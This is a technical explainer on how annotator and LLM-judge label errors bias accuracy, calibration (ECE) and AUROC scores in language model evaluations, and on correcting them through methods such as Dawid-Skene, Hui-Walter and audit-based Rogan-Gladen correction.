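Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate annotators' error rates when nobody knows the true labels. They applied the method to patient records, where several doctors might take a history from the same patient. Because neither the true labels nor the error rates are known, the method starts with a guess at the labels and uses it to estimate how often each annotator errs. It then uses those error rates to work out which labels are probably true, and repeats the two steps.

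The table gives an invented example in which annotators A, B and C label 20 answers. Of the answers that only one of B and C marked as correct, B marked half and C marked the other half.

| Who marked it right | Answers | Initial vote | Probability right after one round | Final probability right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A and one other | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
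| A alone | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| B alone or C alone | 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Nobody | 5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

1. **Initial vote.** The share of annotators who marked an answer right serves as its first probability of being right. These probabilities add up to 10, so the first estimate is that half of the 20 answers are right.
2. **Error rates.** A marked ten answers right. According to the initial vote, 5 × 1 + 4 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.33, or 8, of those are in fact right and 2 are wrong. A's true-acceptance rate is therefore 8/10, or 0.80, and A's false-acceptance rate is 2/10, or 0.20. The same calculation for B and C gives 0.767 and 0.233.
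3. **Updated probabilities.** For each answer, the method multiplies the share of right answers by the probability that right answers would get these labels, and does the same for wrong answers. For the answer that only B and C accepted, this gives 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.767 × 0.767 = 0.059 if it is right and 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.233 × 0.233 = 0.022 if it is wrong. The updated probability that it is right is 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.022), or 0.73.
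4. **Repetition.** The new probabilities replace the initial vote, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the numbers settle.

On two answers, the method ends up choosing A's label over the majority's because A agrees with B on 14 of the 20 answers and with C on 14, while B and C agree on only 12. If their errors are independent, the best explanation is that A is right about 95% of the time and B and C are each right about 72% of the time. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure", and here it takes seven rounds before it favours A.

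Twenty answers are too few to justify overruling a majority, but with hundreds the method has advantages. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that it gives a probability for every label, which an agreement statistic can't do. It also gives no weight to an annotator who labels 90% of answers correct regardless of their content, and it accounts for how common each label is. In one of their examples, two of three annotators choose a label that applies to only 20% of items, and the estimated probability that the label is right is 0.11.

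The method relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that most annotators do better than chance, which has to be assumed because the labels alone would fit equally well if everyone were usually wrong. The second is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an answer is right, one annotator's label doesn't help us predict another's.

Shared mistakes violate conditional independence, and the method counts the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy. If A and B always gave the same labels because they read the same pages, it would estimate that neither ever erred. With only three annotators, the labels may show no sign of the problem. The eight possible combinations of labels give seven independent proportions, from which the method estimates seven quantities (two rates for each annotator and the share of right answers). It can therefore often fit the data perfectly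 even when its assumptions are false.

On Kohli's sentence task, Dawid-Skene labels were correct for 70.7% of items, slightly below the 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another dataset, Dawid-Skene was slightly better, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Hossain and colleagues tested two rules that explicitly allow for shared errors, and neither beat a simple majority vote on any of eight factuality datasets.

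Difficult items can also cause shared mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same hard ones. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter extend the model to estimate how difficult each item is. This should help when annotators disagree about a hard item, but an item they all get wrong in the same way looks just like an easy one.

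### Two annotators and two groups

Two annotators aren't enough for the Dawid-Skene method on a single set of answers. Their labels give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: each annotator's true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates, and the share of right answers. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that splitting the items into two groups solves this. Two groups give six proportions for six unknowns, since the second group adds only its own share of right answers.

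The two groups must contain different shares of right answers, and each annotator's error rates must be the same in both. As before, the annotators must do better than chance, and their errors must be independent given the true label.

Hui and Walter applied this to two tuberculosis tests, using results for 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among sanatorium patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. Hui and Walter thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption was doubtful in their example because both tests were skin tests, but the comparison with culture-confirmed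 cases suggests it did little harm.

In a language model evaluation, the two groups could be the model's high-confidence and low-confidence answers, which is how Hanada and Futami apply the result. The length effect described earlier could then violate the requirement that both groups have equal error rates.

Annotators who use the same search engine are likely to violate conditional independence, because similar queries return similar results, which can lead annotators to make the same mistakes. For example, in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge 180 political statements with a search engine built for the study. The workers' judgments were reliable when compared with those of experts, but workers who entered similar queries could still have shared mistakes.

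Shared errors can badly distort the estimates. Suppose two annotators each have a 15% error rate, and misleading search results cause both to err on the same 10% of answers, as in the majority example. If 80% of the answers in one group and 40% in the other are right, the Hui-Walter equations put each annotator's error rate at about 5%, because most of the shared mistakes count as correct labels. Labelling more answers wouldn't correct this, but having one annotator search the web while the other works from primary records would help.

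### When competent people disagree

Annotators sometimes still disagree about an item after reading the question carefully and looking at the same evidence. An evaluator can then drop the item, force a single label on it, or keep the distribution of judgments as a soft label (for example, 60% of annotators chose "right").

The best way to handle a disputed item depends on why people disagree. If two websites give different dates for Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, there is still one true date. But people may reasonably disagree about whether "The street was quiet" follows from "A man walked down the street alone", and no record will settle that disagreement.

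Baan, Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that the majority label is the wrong standard for items on which people disagree. They imagine a classifier whose probabilities exactly match how people's judgments divide on every item. If 60% of people choose a label, the classifier gives that label a probability of 60%. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is lower. It therefore counts as underconfident under the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE). To get a perfect ECE, it would have to give the majority label a probability of 100% even when people are divided.

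The test used about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. The ideal classifier had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task. The pairs had been chosen for borderline agreement, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary data, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

As an alternative, Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and the human ones for each item. With f_c for the model's probability of label c and π_c for the share of people who chose it, this is:

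DistCE = ½ × Σ_c | f_c − π_c |

If people split 60/40 and the model's probabilities are 80/20, the distance is 0.2. A standard adjustment that softens a model's probabilities made RoBERTa look well calibrated, cutting its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced its average distance from the human judgments only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Soft labels can also go directly into the ECE formula. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, replaces the accuracy in each group of answers with the mean soft label:

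SMECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | mean soft label in b − mean confidence in b |

One objection to Baan and colleagues is that a factual question has one answer even when annotators split. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a correct date, but only three of five annotators accept it because the other two misread a source. Calibrating against the 60% vote would penalise the model for the annotators' mistakes. Such splits are common even when every question has a clear answer. Five independent annotators who are each right 85% of the time will disagree on 56% of questions.

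An experiment by Hanada and Futami supports this reply. They used photographs, each labelled by three people, and reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Adjusting a classifier's confidence to match the average human vote improved its calibration against the votes but worsened it against the dataset's original labels.

The two positions are compatible, because Baan and colleagues are concerned with items that have no single right label. They acknowledge that distinguishing real disagreement from careless labelling is an important challenge, and that estimating the distribution of human labels requires many labels per item. For truthfulness evaluations, where most questions are factual, the sensible default is to look for evidence that settles the dispute. If the dispute arises because the question is ambiguous, rewriting the question is better than taking a vote.

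A soft label can still be useful for a factual question if it expresses the probability that the answer is right, which the Dawid-Skene method tries to estimate. This probability may be very different from the share of annotators who accepted the answer. In the table above, two of the three annotators accepted the answer that A rejected, so its vote share is 0.67, but its estimated probability of being right is 0.28. Either number could be used in Leznik's formula, so anyone who publishes soft labels should state which one they used.

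### How dropping disputed items changes calibration

Evaluation developers can drop disputed items instead of labeling them, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA questions on which the two annotators' answers differed. But disputed items often differ from the rest in ways that affect a model's score. The table shows an invented evaluation of 1,000 answers.

| Items | Number | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
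|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Disputed | 200 | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 84% | +2 points |

On the full set, the model is right 820 times and overconfident by 2 points. If the evaluator drops the disputed items, the model looks underconfident by 5 points. A developer who saw only that result might raise all the model's confidences by 5 points. The model would then be perfectly calibrated on the clear items, but overconfident by 35 points on the disputed ones and by 7 points overall.

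The 2-point figure is also misleading because underconfidence on the clear items cancels most of the overconfidence on the disputed ones. If the two sets fell into separate confidence groups, the ECE would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30, or 10 points. Evaluators should report results for clear and disputed items separately as well as together.

Forcing labels on the disputed items helps only if the labels are reasonably accurate. If annotators in effect flip a coin to label each disputed answer right or wrong, measured accuracy on those items will be about 50% however good the model is. We could then learn nothing about the model from the 30 points of overconfidence in the table.

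If each disputed item has a true answer that nobody can determine, the evaluator can still calculate limits on the model's overall accuracy. It would be 72% if the model got all 200 disputed items wrong and 92% if it got them all right. With a mean confidence of 84%, the model could be anywhere from 12 points overconfident to 8 points underconfident.

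## How label errors change accuracy and calibration scores

However carefully evaluators combine their labels, some of the final labels will be wrong. An evaluator with rough values for s, the share of right answers that a labeller marks right, and f, the share of wrong answers that a labeller marks right, can estimate how far these errors will move each score. The change in accuracy takes one line of algebra to calculate, and the same algebra applies within each confidence group for calibration error. AUROC takes a little more work because it depends on pairs of answers.

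### Accuracy

Suppose a model answers a share A of the questions correctly. The labeller accepts a share s of those answers and a share f of the others, so:

observed accuracy = s × A + f × (1 − A) = f + (s − f) × A

A strict judge might mark 80% of right answers as correct (s = 0.80) and 4% of wrong answers as correct (f = 0.04). Under this judge, a model that is right on 80% of questions scores 64.8%, and one that is right on 70% scores 57.2%. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.6 because every gap is multiplied by s − f, which is 0.76 here.

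Label errors make a model score too high if its true accuracy is below f / (1 − s + f), and too low if it is above. For the strict judge this threshold is about 17%, so nearly every model scores too low. For a lenient judge that accepts 95% of correct answers (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.20), the threshold is 80%. With that judge, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 87.5%.

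Two models stay in the right order if s is greater than f and the labeller has the same s and f on both models' answers, but a judge's s and f often differ between models. In the Helsinki study, GPT-5-mini's labels widened the gap between Mistral's and Llama's hallucination rates, even with the correctness prompt. A judge with the same s and f for both models could not have widened it, because it would have multiplied the true gap by s − f, which can't be more than 1.

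### Calibration within confidence groups

The formula also applies within each confidence group if, as Hanada and Futami assume, the labeller's errors don't depend on confidence. The table shows the results for a perfectly calibrated model, first with 5% of labels flipped at random (s = 0.95, f = 0.05) and then with labels from the strict judge.

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy with 5% random flips | Accuracy with the strict judge |
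|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 68% | 57.2% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 76.2% |

Randomly flipping 5% of the labels makes this model look overconfident when its confidence is above 50%, and the effect grows with confidence. Among 100 answers at 95% confidence, the flips mark an average of 4.75 right answers as wrong and only 0.25 wrong answers as right. Below 50% the effect reverses, so a group of answers with a true accuracy of 20% would have a measured accuracy of 23%. Measured accuracy can't exceed 95% on average, however good the model is. A model that is right 99% of the time when it states 99% confidence will appear to be right only 94.1% of the time.

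The strict judge distorts the ECE much more than the random flips do. If the three groups are equally large, the ECE should be zero, but it is 0.02 with the random flips and 0.13 with the strict judge.

The same judge can make a badly calibrated model look perfectly calibrated. Suppose another model has the same accuracy in each group but states confidences of 42%, 57.2% and 76.2%. This model is underconfident by 8, 12.8 and 18.8 points, for a true ECE of 0.13. Under the strict judge's labels, the model's accuracy in each group exactly equals its stated confidence, so its measured ECE is zero. An evaluator who ranked the two models by measured ECE would put them in the wrong order.

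Adjusting a model's confidence to fit such labels can make its real calibration worse, as it did with Hanada and Futami's animal and vehicle photographs. Hanada and Futami also trained standard classifiers on four tabular datasets, including records of credit defaults, and simulated two to four annotators who mislabelled held-out rows at fixed rates. They then used three methods to fit the classifiers' confidence to the average of the annotators' labels. ECE against the original labels rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method and barely changed in the other. On the mortgage dataset HMDA, it rose from 6.4 points to between 11.4 and 15.3, depending on the method.

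A majority vote can still make the bias much smaller. In one of Hanada and Futami's simulations, three annotators wrongly accept 8%, 13% and 18% of negative cases and wrongly reject 16%, 11% and 6% of positive ones. In a group with a true accuracy of 95%, the average of their votes would show 85%. Their majority vote would show 92% if their errors are independent.

When error rates do vary with confidence, each group needs its own s and f. With the subscript b for a group:

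observed ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | f_b + (s_b − f_b) × accuracy in b − mean confidence in b |

For example, a judge might accept 95% of the right answers in the 95% group but only 60% of those in the 50% group, because the less confident answers are longer. If f is 0.04 in both groups, their measured accuracies are 90% and 32%. The model then looks overconfident by about 5 points in the 95% group and 18 points in the 50% group, which is the opposite of the pattern random flips produce.

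### AUROC under random errors

To measure AUROC, an evaluator compares answers marked right with answers marked wrong. Let u be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and v the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the labeller's errors don't depend on confidence, a pair with one answer of each kind falls into one of three cases:

- Both labels are correct, with probability u × v. The answer marked right has the higher confidence with probability AUROC.
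- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − u) × (1 − v). The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is 1 − AUROC.
- One label is wrong. The pair consists of two right answers or two wrong ones, so the probability is one half.

Adding these up and simplifying gives:

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (u + v − 1) × (AUROC − 0.5)

Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent four-term expression. Their paper uses "TPR" (true-positive rate) for u, but most papers use it for s, so a reader who substitutes s for TPR in their formula will get wrong results.

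If right and wrong answers are equally common and every label flips with probability p, both u and v are 1 − p. The result is then the simple formula quoted earlier from Ielanskyi and colleagues:

observed AUROC = (1 − 2p) × AUROC + p

With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74.

The balance assumption matters a lot for strong models. The table shows how the measured AUROC changes as accuracy rises when the true AUROC is 0.80.

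| True accuracy | 10% random flips | Strict judge (s = 0.80, f = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.60 |

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, an average of 9 right answers will be marked wrong, along with 9 of the 10 wrong answers. About half of the answers marked wrong are then actually right. A label error rate that seems acceptable on a hard benchmark can therefore make AUROC nearly useless on an easy one.

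A theorem by Amit and colleagues, who built the SALT benchmark of computable tasks, provides a check on the balanced case. For a balanced set of N answers with e random label errors, the expected shift in an AUROC of A is:

expected shift ≈ (e / N) × | 2A − 1 |

With e/N = p, the simple formula gives the same result, because A − [(1 − 2p) × A + p] = p × (2A − 1). For an AUROC of 0.80 and 10% errors, both give a drop of 0.06. Amit and colleagues also simulated confidence measures with true AUROCs from 0.5 to 1 and error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the simulated drops matched the theorem. The drop is larger for better measures. With 10% errors, a perfect measure falls from 1 to 0.90, while one that is no better than chance stays at 0.50.

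### When the ranking survives

Random errors pull every confidence measure's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, because u and v depend on the labeller and the answers but not on the measure. In the balanced case with 10% flips, two measures with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would have measured AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, but the order stays the same on average.

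The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling noise. Detecting a gap of 0.04 as reliably as one of 0.05 takes about 1.6 times as many answers, because the required number is proportional to the inverse square of the gap.

This protection applies when comparing confidence measures on the same answers, but not when comparing different models, because their accuracies may differ. Suppose one model is right half the time and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.75, while another is right 90% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the measured AUROC falls to 0.70 for the less accurate model and 0.65 for the more accurate one. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the less accurate model's confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

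### When errors depend on confidence or length

Errors that fall on particular answers can do much more harm than random ones. Amit and colleagues show that, in a set of N answers, half right and half wrong, e label errors can shift AUROC by at most about 2e/N, whatever its true value. The bound comes from considering a right answer with higher confidence than every wrong one. Marking it wrong removes all of its correctly ranked pairs at once, and because there are N/2 right answers, those make up 2/N of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

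With 10% of labels wrong, this bound allows a true AUROC of 0.80 to appear as anything from 0.60 to 1.00. An uninformative measure could score nearly 0.70 instead of 0.50, though random errors would leave it at 0.50. These are extremes, but an ordinary labeller's errors can cause part of this distortion. In the ten invented answers used to introduce AUROC, two unlucky label errors raised it from 0.71 to 0.96.

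Santilli and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is too high if a labeller is more likely to wrongly accept confident answers or wrongly reject unconfident ones, and too low if it errs the other way. Usually neither the confidence measure nor the labeller uses the other's output, so their errors can be linked only through the question or the answer. Length is the obvious link. Santilli and colleagues also suggest rare words, which can lower both a model's confidence and an answer's overlap with the reference.

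In an invented example of how answer length alone can distort scores, a labeller judges 100 answers and makes only one kind of mistake, marking most of the long correct ones as wrong.

| Answers | Number | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Right and long | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong and short | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong and long | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are short, so length does not predict correctness. A confidence measure that only prefers short answers therefore has a true AUROC of 0.50, counting ties as half, but it scores 0.74 against these labels. A good measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 and no connection to length scores lower, at 0.71, because the 20 label errors affect it like random errors.

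Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for label errors that depend on the answer. It combines the AUROC on correctly labelled answers with the AUROC on mislabelled ones, and the bias grows with the number of mislabelled answers and the difference between the two AUROCs. But the formula assigns one half to every pair with one wrong label. This is a poor approximation when length causes the errors, because most of the distortion in the example comes from those pairs. The formula would put the length measure at about 0.6 instead of 0.74.

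### Length bias in real evaluations

Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the labeller and keeping the answers and confidence measures fixed. Four small models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, using one complete sentence per answer. For SQuAD, the models also received the passage containing the answer.

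Three of the seven labellers were word-overlap scores, and two were scores that compare numerical representations of the texts. The other two were AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree, and Qwen2.5-72B, used as an LLM judge. The researchers compared eight confidence measures and used answer length as a baseline.

The ranking of the measures changed with the labeller. Three of them moved dramatically:

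- **Sequence probability** is the product of word-piece probabilities described earlier, which falls as answers get longer.
- **Perplexity** averages over the word-pieces instead, which removes that automatic penalty.
- **Probes** are small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activity. They learn from labelled answers, so they can also learn the labeller's mistakes.

Santilli and colleagues think the length effect that made their character-count baseline competitive may also have inflated sequence probability's ranking in LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark that used ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

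To decide which labels to trust, human raters scored 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, with four ratings per answer. Labels from the LLM judge and AlignScore matched the human ratings best, followed by those from a strict version of ROUGE-L that accepts an answer only if it contains all of the reference's words in order. The ranking of the confidence measures was also more stable under these three labellers.

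This is fairly strong evidence that the overlap scores distort rankings, but weaker evidence that the LLM judge gives the true ranking. The raters compared each answer with its reference and were told not to use their own knowledge, so a wrong reference would mislead both them and the judge. They also accepted added details that didn't contradict the reference, even if the details were false. A measure that gives low confidence to long, embellished answers would therefore get no credit when the added details were invented. All 450 answers also came from one model, and length and style vary between models. Ranking the confidence measures directly against the human labels would be a useful further test.

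Using a threshold to turn overlap scores into labels adds more error. Published evaluations have used ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and a bad choice gives nearly every answer the same label. The best threshold also depends on the dataset and on how wordy the answers are, so a value tuned on one model may not work for another.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using LLM judges and checking them against human labels for each new task. The strict version of ROUGE-L avoids the length problem because it ignores extra words. However, this means a model can score well by listing several answers, as long as the right one is among them.

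### Choosing a favourable labeller

A researcher who chooses the labeller can also determine, perhaps unintentionally, which confidence measure ranks highest. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested this on answers from Llama 3, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 models to questions in three datasets, CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD v2. For each of 14 confidence measures, they counted how often it ranked in the top three, first with an average over several LLM judges and then with whichever labeller and settings favoured it most. The table shows seven of the measures.

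| Confidence measure | Top three, average over judges | Top three, most favourable labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 38% | 69% |
| Probability of the least likely word-piece | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56% | 67% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times, and TokenSAR gives more weight to the word-pieces that matter most to the meaning. Picking the most favourable labeller can hardly make a measure look worse, so some increase was inevitable. The size of the increases is more informative. Perplexity, for example, goes from trailing other methods to being a leading method in almost half of the tests, even though the answers and confidences stay the same.

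Even with the average over judges, answer length ranked in the top three of 14 measures 31% of the time, compared with 21% for a measure picked at random. This doesn't fit well with the Apple study. Length may actually predict errors on these datasets, since a model may write longer answers to questions it can't answer correctly. Or the judges may have wrongly rejected long answers, since the Helsinki judges tended to make more mistakes on them. The two studies also used different models and shared only some datasets. Labels from people who check the facts themselves could distinguish between these explanations, but averaging over more judges couldn't.

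Some of the disagreement between labellers comes from software. BLEU and ROUGE-2 are scores based on overlapping word sequences. In a widely used implementation, BLEU returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, and ROUGE-2 returns zero if either has fewer than two. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so BLEU marks many replies wrong even when they match the reference exactly, and s is zero on those questions.

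### Averaging judges and using exact labels

Ielanskyi and colleagues compute the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the AUROCs, so that results depend less on one labeller. Their judges were versions of Llama 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, two sizes of Qwen, and DeepSeek-V3. With two prompts and two settings for randomness, they made 16 configurations in total. All of this cost about $40 in fees, so cost is not a good reason to rely on a single judge.

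With one judge, the standard deviation of a measure's AUROC reached 0.04. This gives a 95% range of about ±0.08, which is as large as many differences between methods, so a published AUROC can depend substantially on the choice of judge. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

The halving of the standard deviation is less informative. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing from the AUROCs they had already computed, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of a single draw. It would have halved even if every judge had the same bias. Kohli's results for nine judges showed that language models share many mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove the errors that judges share.

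Another remedy is to use tasks that need no judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where unit tests check whether a program works, and COLLIE, where a model must write text that meets formal constraints and a program checks the result. They also used COLLIE to test the judges against exact labels, and the judges did badly. The standard prompt asked whether the answer meant the same as the reference, but many different texts can satisfy the same constraints. Only the largest judges, with a prompt that presented the reference as an example, produced a ranking of the confidence measures at all similar to the one based on exact labels.

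Evaluating on tasks with exact labels removes labelling error but changes what the evaluation measures. In these experiments, the best confidence measure varied with the kind of task, so a measure that reliably finds faulty code may be mediocre at finding false statements about history.

They also recommend Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, for summarising results across many datasets and models. Every measure starts at 1,000 points. Each game compares two measures on a randomly chosen combination of model and dataset, and the one with the higher AUROC takes points from the other. After 100,000 games, a 400-point lead means odds of roughly ten to one that the higher-rated measure will win a game. The method is convenient and works even when some results are missing, but it can't correct the labels. If a length-biased labeller favours a measure on every dataset, that measure will win its games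 and finish with a high rating.

### When the judge shares the model's misconceptions

Santilli and colleagues worry more when the same language model supplies both the judgement and part of the confidence measure, because its errors could then inflate the result. They add that such errors are fairly rare, which limits the damage. Their rarity is less reassuring if the errors occur on confident answers. A model is often confident in a false claim because the claim appeared many times in its training data, and a judge trained on the same web pages may also label the claim as true.

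Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 answers at 50% confidence, of which 50 are right. Fifteen of the 20 wrong answers at 95% confidence are popular misconceptions that the judge also gets wrong, so it marks them as right. It makes no errors in labeling the other 185 answers.

| Score | With correct labels | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 72.5% |
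| Accuracy in the 95% group | 80% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.075 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Only 7.5% of the labels are wrong, but the model's measured overconfidence has disappeared, and its confidence seems much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

An evaluator who knew only the judge's overall error rates, which are s = 1 and f = 15/70 (0.21) across all 200 answers, would not predict this. If the errors were random, the formulas would give an accuracy of 84% in the 95% group and a slight drop in AUROC, to 0.65. The actual errors raise AUROC, and by much more, because f is 0.75 in the 95% group and zero in the other.

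A correct reference answer prevents many of these errors because the judge can compare the reply with it instead of relying on memory. The risk is greatest when there is no reference, when the reference contains the same misconception, or when the judge must assess details that the reference doesn't mention. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a judge from another company helps only partly.

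There is little direct evidence on how often shared misconceptions affect published calibration scores. Santilli and colleagues didn't use questions chosen for popular misconceptions. Ielanskyi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA because reviewers asked for it, but left it out of their statistics. They thought a model's answers to its questions depend mostly on how developers selected and ordered the training data, so they were unsure what kind of uncertainty the results would measure. Leaving TruthfulQA out is reasonable for comparing confidence measures in general, but it excludes the questions on which shared misconceptions are most likely to affect the scores.

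The problem also distorts comparisons between older and newer models. Suppose a newer model correctly answers the questions about those 15 misconceptions, again at 95% confidence. It is right on 95 of the 100 answers in that group, so it is perfectly calibrated there. The judge still treats the misconceptions as true, so it marks all 15 answers wrong and puts the model's accuracy at 80%. The newer model then looks overconfident by 15 points, while the older model, which really was overconfident by 15 points, looks perfectly calibrated.

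## Auditing the labels and correcting the scores

An evaluator who knows how often a labeller errs can invert the previous section's formulas to calculate the true score from the measured one. The error rates come from an audit, in which people relabel a sample of the answers more carefully.

### Drawing the audit sample

The evaluator should draw the audit sample at random from the scored answers. Checking odd-looking answers is a good way to find mistakes, but it can't show how common mistakes are. The auditors shouldn't see the labels they are checking, and they need better evidence than the first labeller had, such as primary records instead of search results.

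The size of the sample depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin d. For a 95% interval:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points requires a sample of 384 answers. If the evaluation has only 1,000 answers, about 280 are enough, because the sample then covers a sizable share of them.

That calculation covers only the overall error rate. Correcting a score requires separate estimates of s, the share of right answers that the labeller accepts, and f, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a model is right 90% of the time, a sample of 384 answers contains only about 38 wrong ones. If the labeller accepts 10% of wrong answers, the margin of error on f is then nearly 10 points. Oversampling the answers that the labeller rejected therefore makes sense for a strong model, as long as the evaluator records each answer's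 chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

### Rechecking only the failures

Auditors very commonly save work by checking only the answers marked wrong and correcting any mistaken labels. These corrections can only raise the model's score.

Suppose a model is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a lenient judge accepts 760 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is 80%, which is correct because the two kinds of error cancel out. If someone carefully rechecks the 200 rejected answers, they will find 40 that were right, and the score will rise to 84%. The 40 wrong answers that the judge accepted still count as right because nobody rechecked them. The recheck halves the number of label errors but makes the score less accurate. Developers who recheck only their own model's failures also gain an advantage over rivals whose failures nobody rechecked.

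A related problem affects *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), an otherwise careful study of label errors. The researchers examined four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark that tests whether a short text is consistent with a source passage. They used an ensemble of four language models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with four prompts, to relabel 160 examples from each dataset. Where the ensemble disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers labelled the example again without seeing either label, then discussed any differences.

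| Dataset | Task | Ensemble disagreed with the label | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

One source passage in BEGIN describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's 2016 presidential nominee. The text to check was "She is the nominee in 2016", and the original label was "inconsistent".

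These percentages imply that the experts sided with the ensemble in about 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%. Replacing every disputed label with the ensemble's would therefore have introduced more errors than it removed. But when the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels it disputed were wrong. Crowd workers would have been poor auditors, because when three of them labelled each of 400 examples, their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.07.

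Relabelling changed the models' scores considerably.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 | 71% | 81% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained first on a related task | 87% | 87% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 76% | 73% |

In Nahum and colleagues' ranking of nine models by AUROC, DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from second under the original labels to eighth under the corrected ones. They had trained both versions of it on other examples from the same datasets, so it may have learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which would have been scored as correct under the original labels.

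However, every correction moved a label towards the ensemble's prediction, and the ensemble included GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Nobody rechecked the roughly 458 examples on which the ensemble matched the original label. If 5% of those labels are wrong and GPT-4 makes the same mistakes, its true accuracy is 3.6 points below the corrected figure. On the same assumption, about 14% would have to be wrong to cancel the whole ten-point gain, so much of the gain is probably real. The experts could have estimated how many of the 458 labels are wrong by relabelling a random hundred of them.

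### Correcting an accuracy score

The previous section showed that observed accuracy equals f + (s − f) × A, where A is the true accuracy. Solving for A gives:

A = (observed accuracy − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge accepts 62% of 1,000 answers. Auditors label another 200 answers drawn at random from the same evaluation and find 150 right and 50 wrong. The judge had accepted 120 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, so s is 0.80 and f is 0.04. The corrected accuracy is (0.62 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), or 76%.

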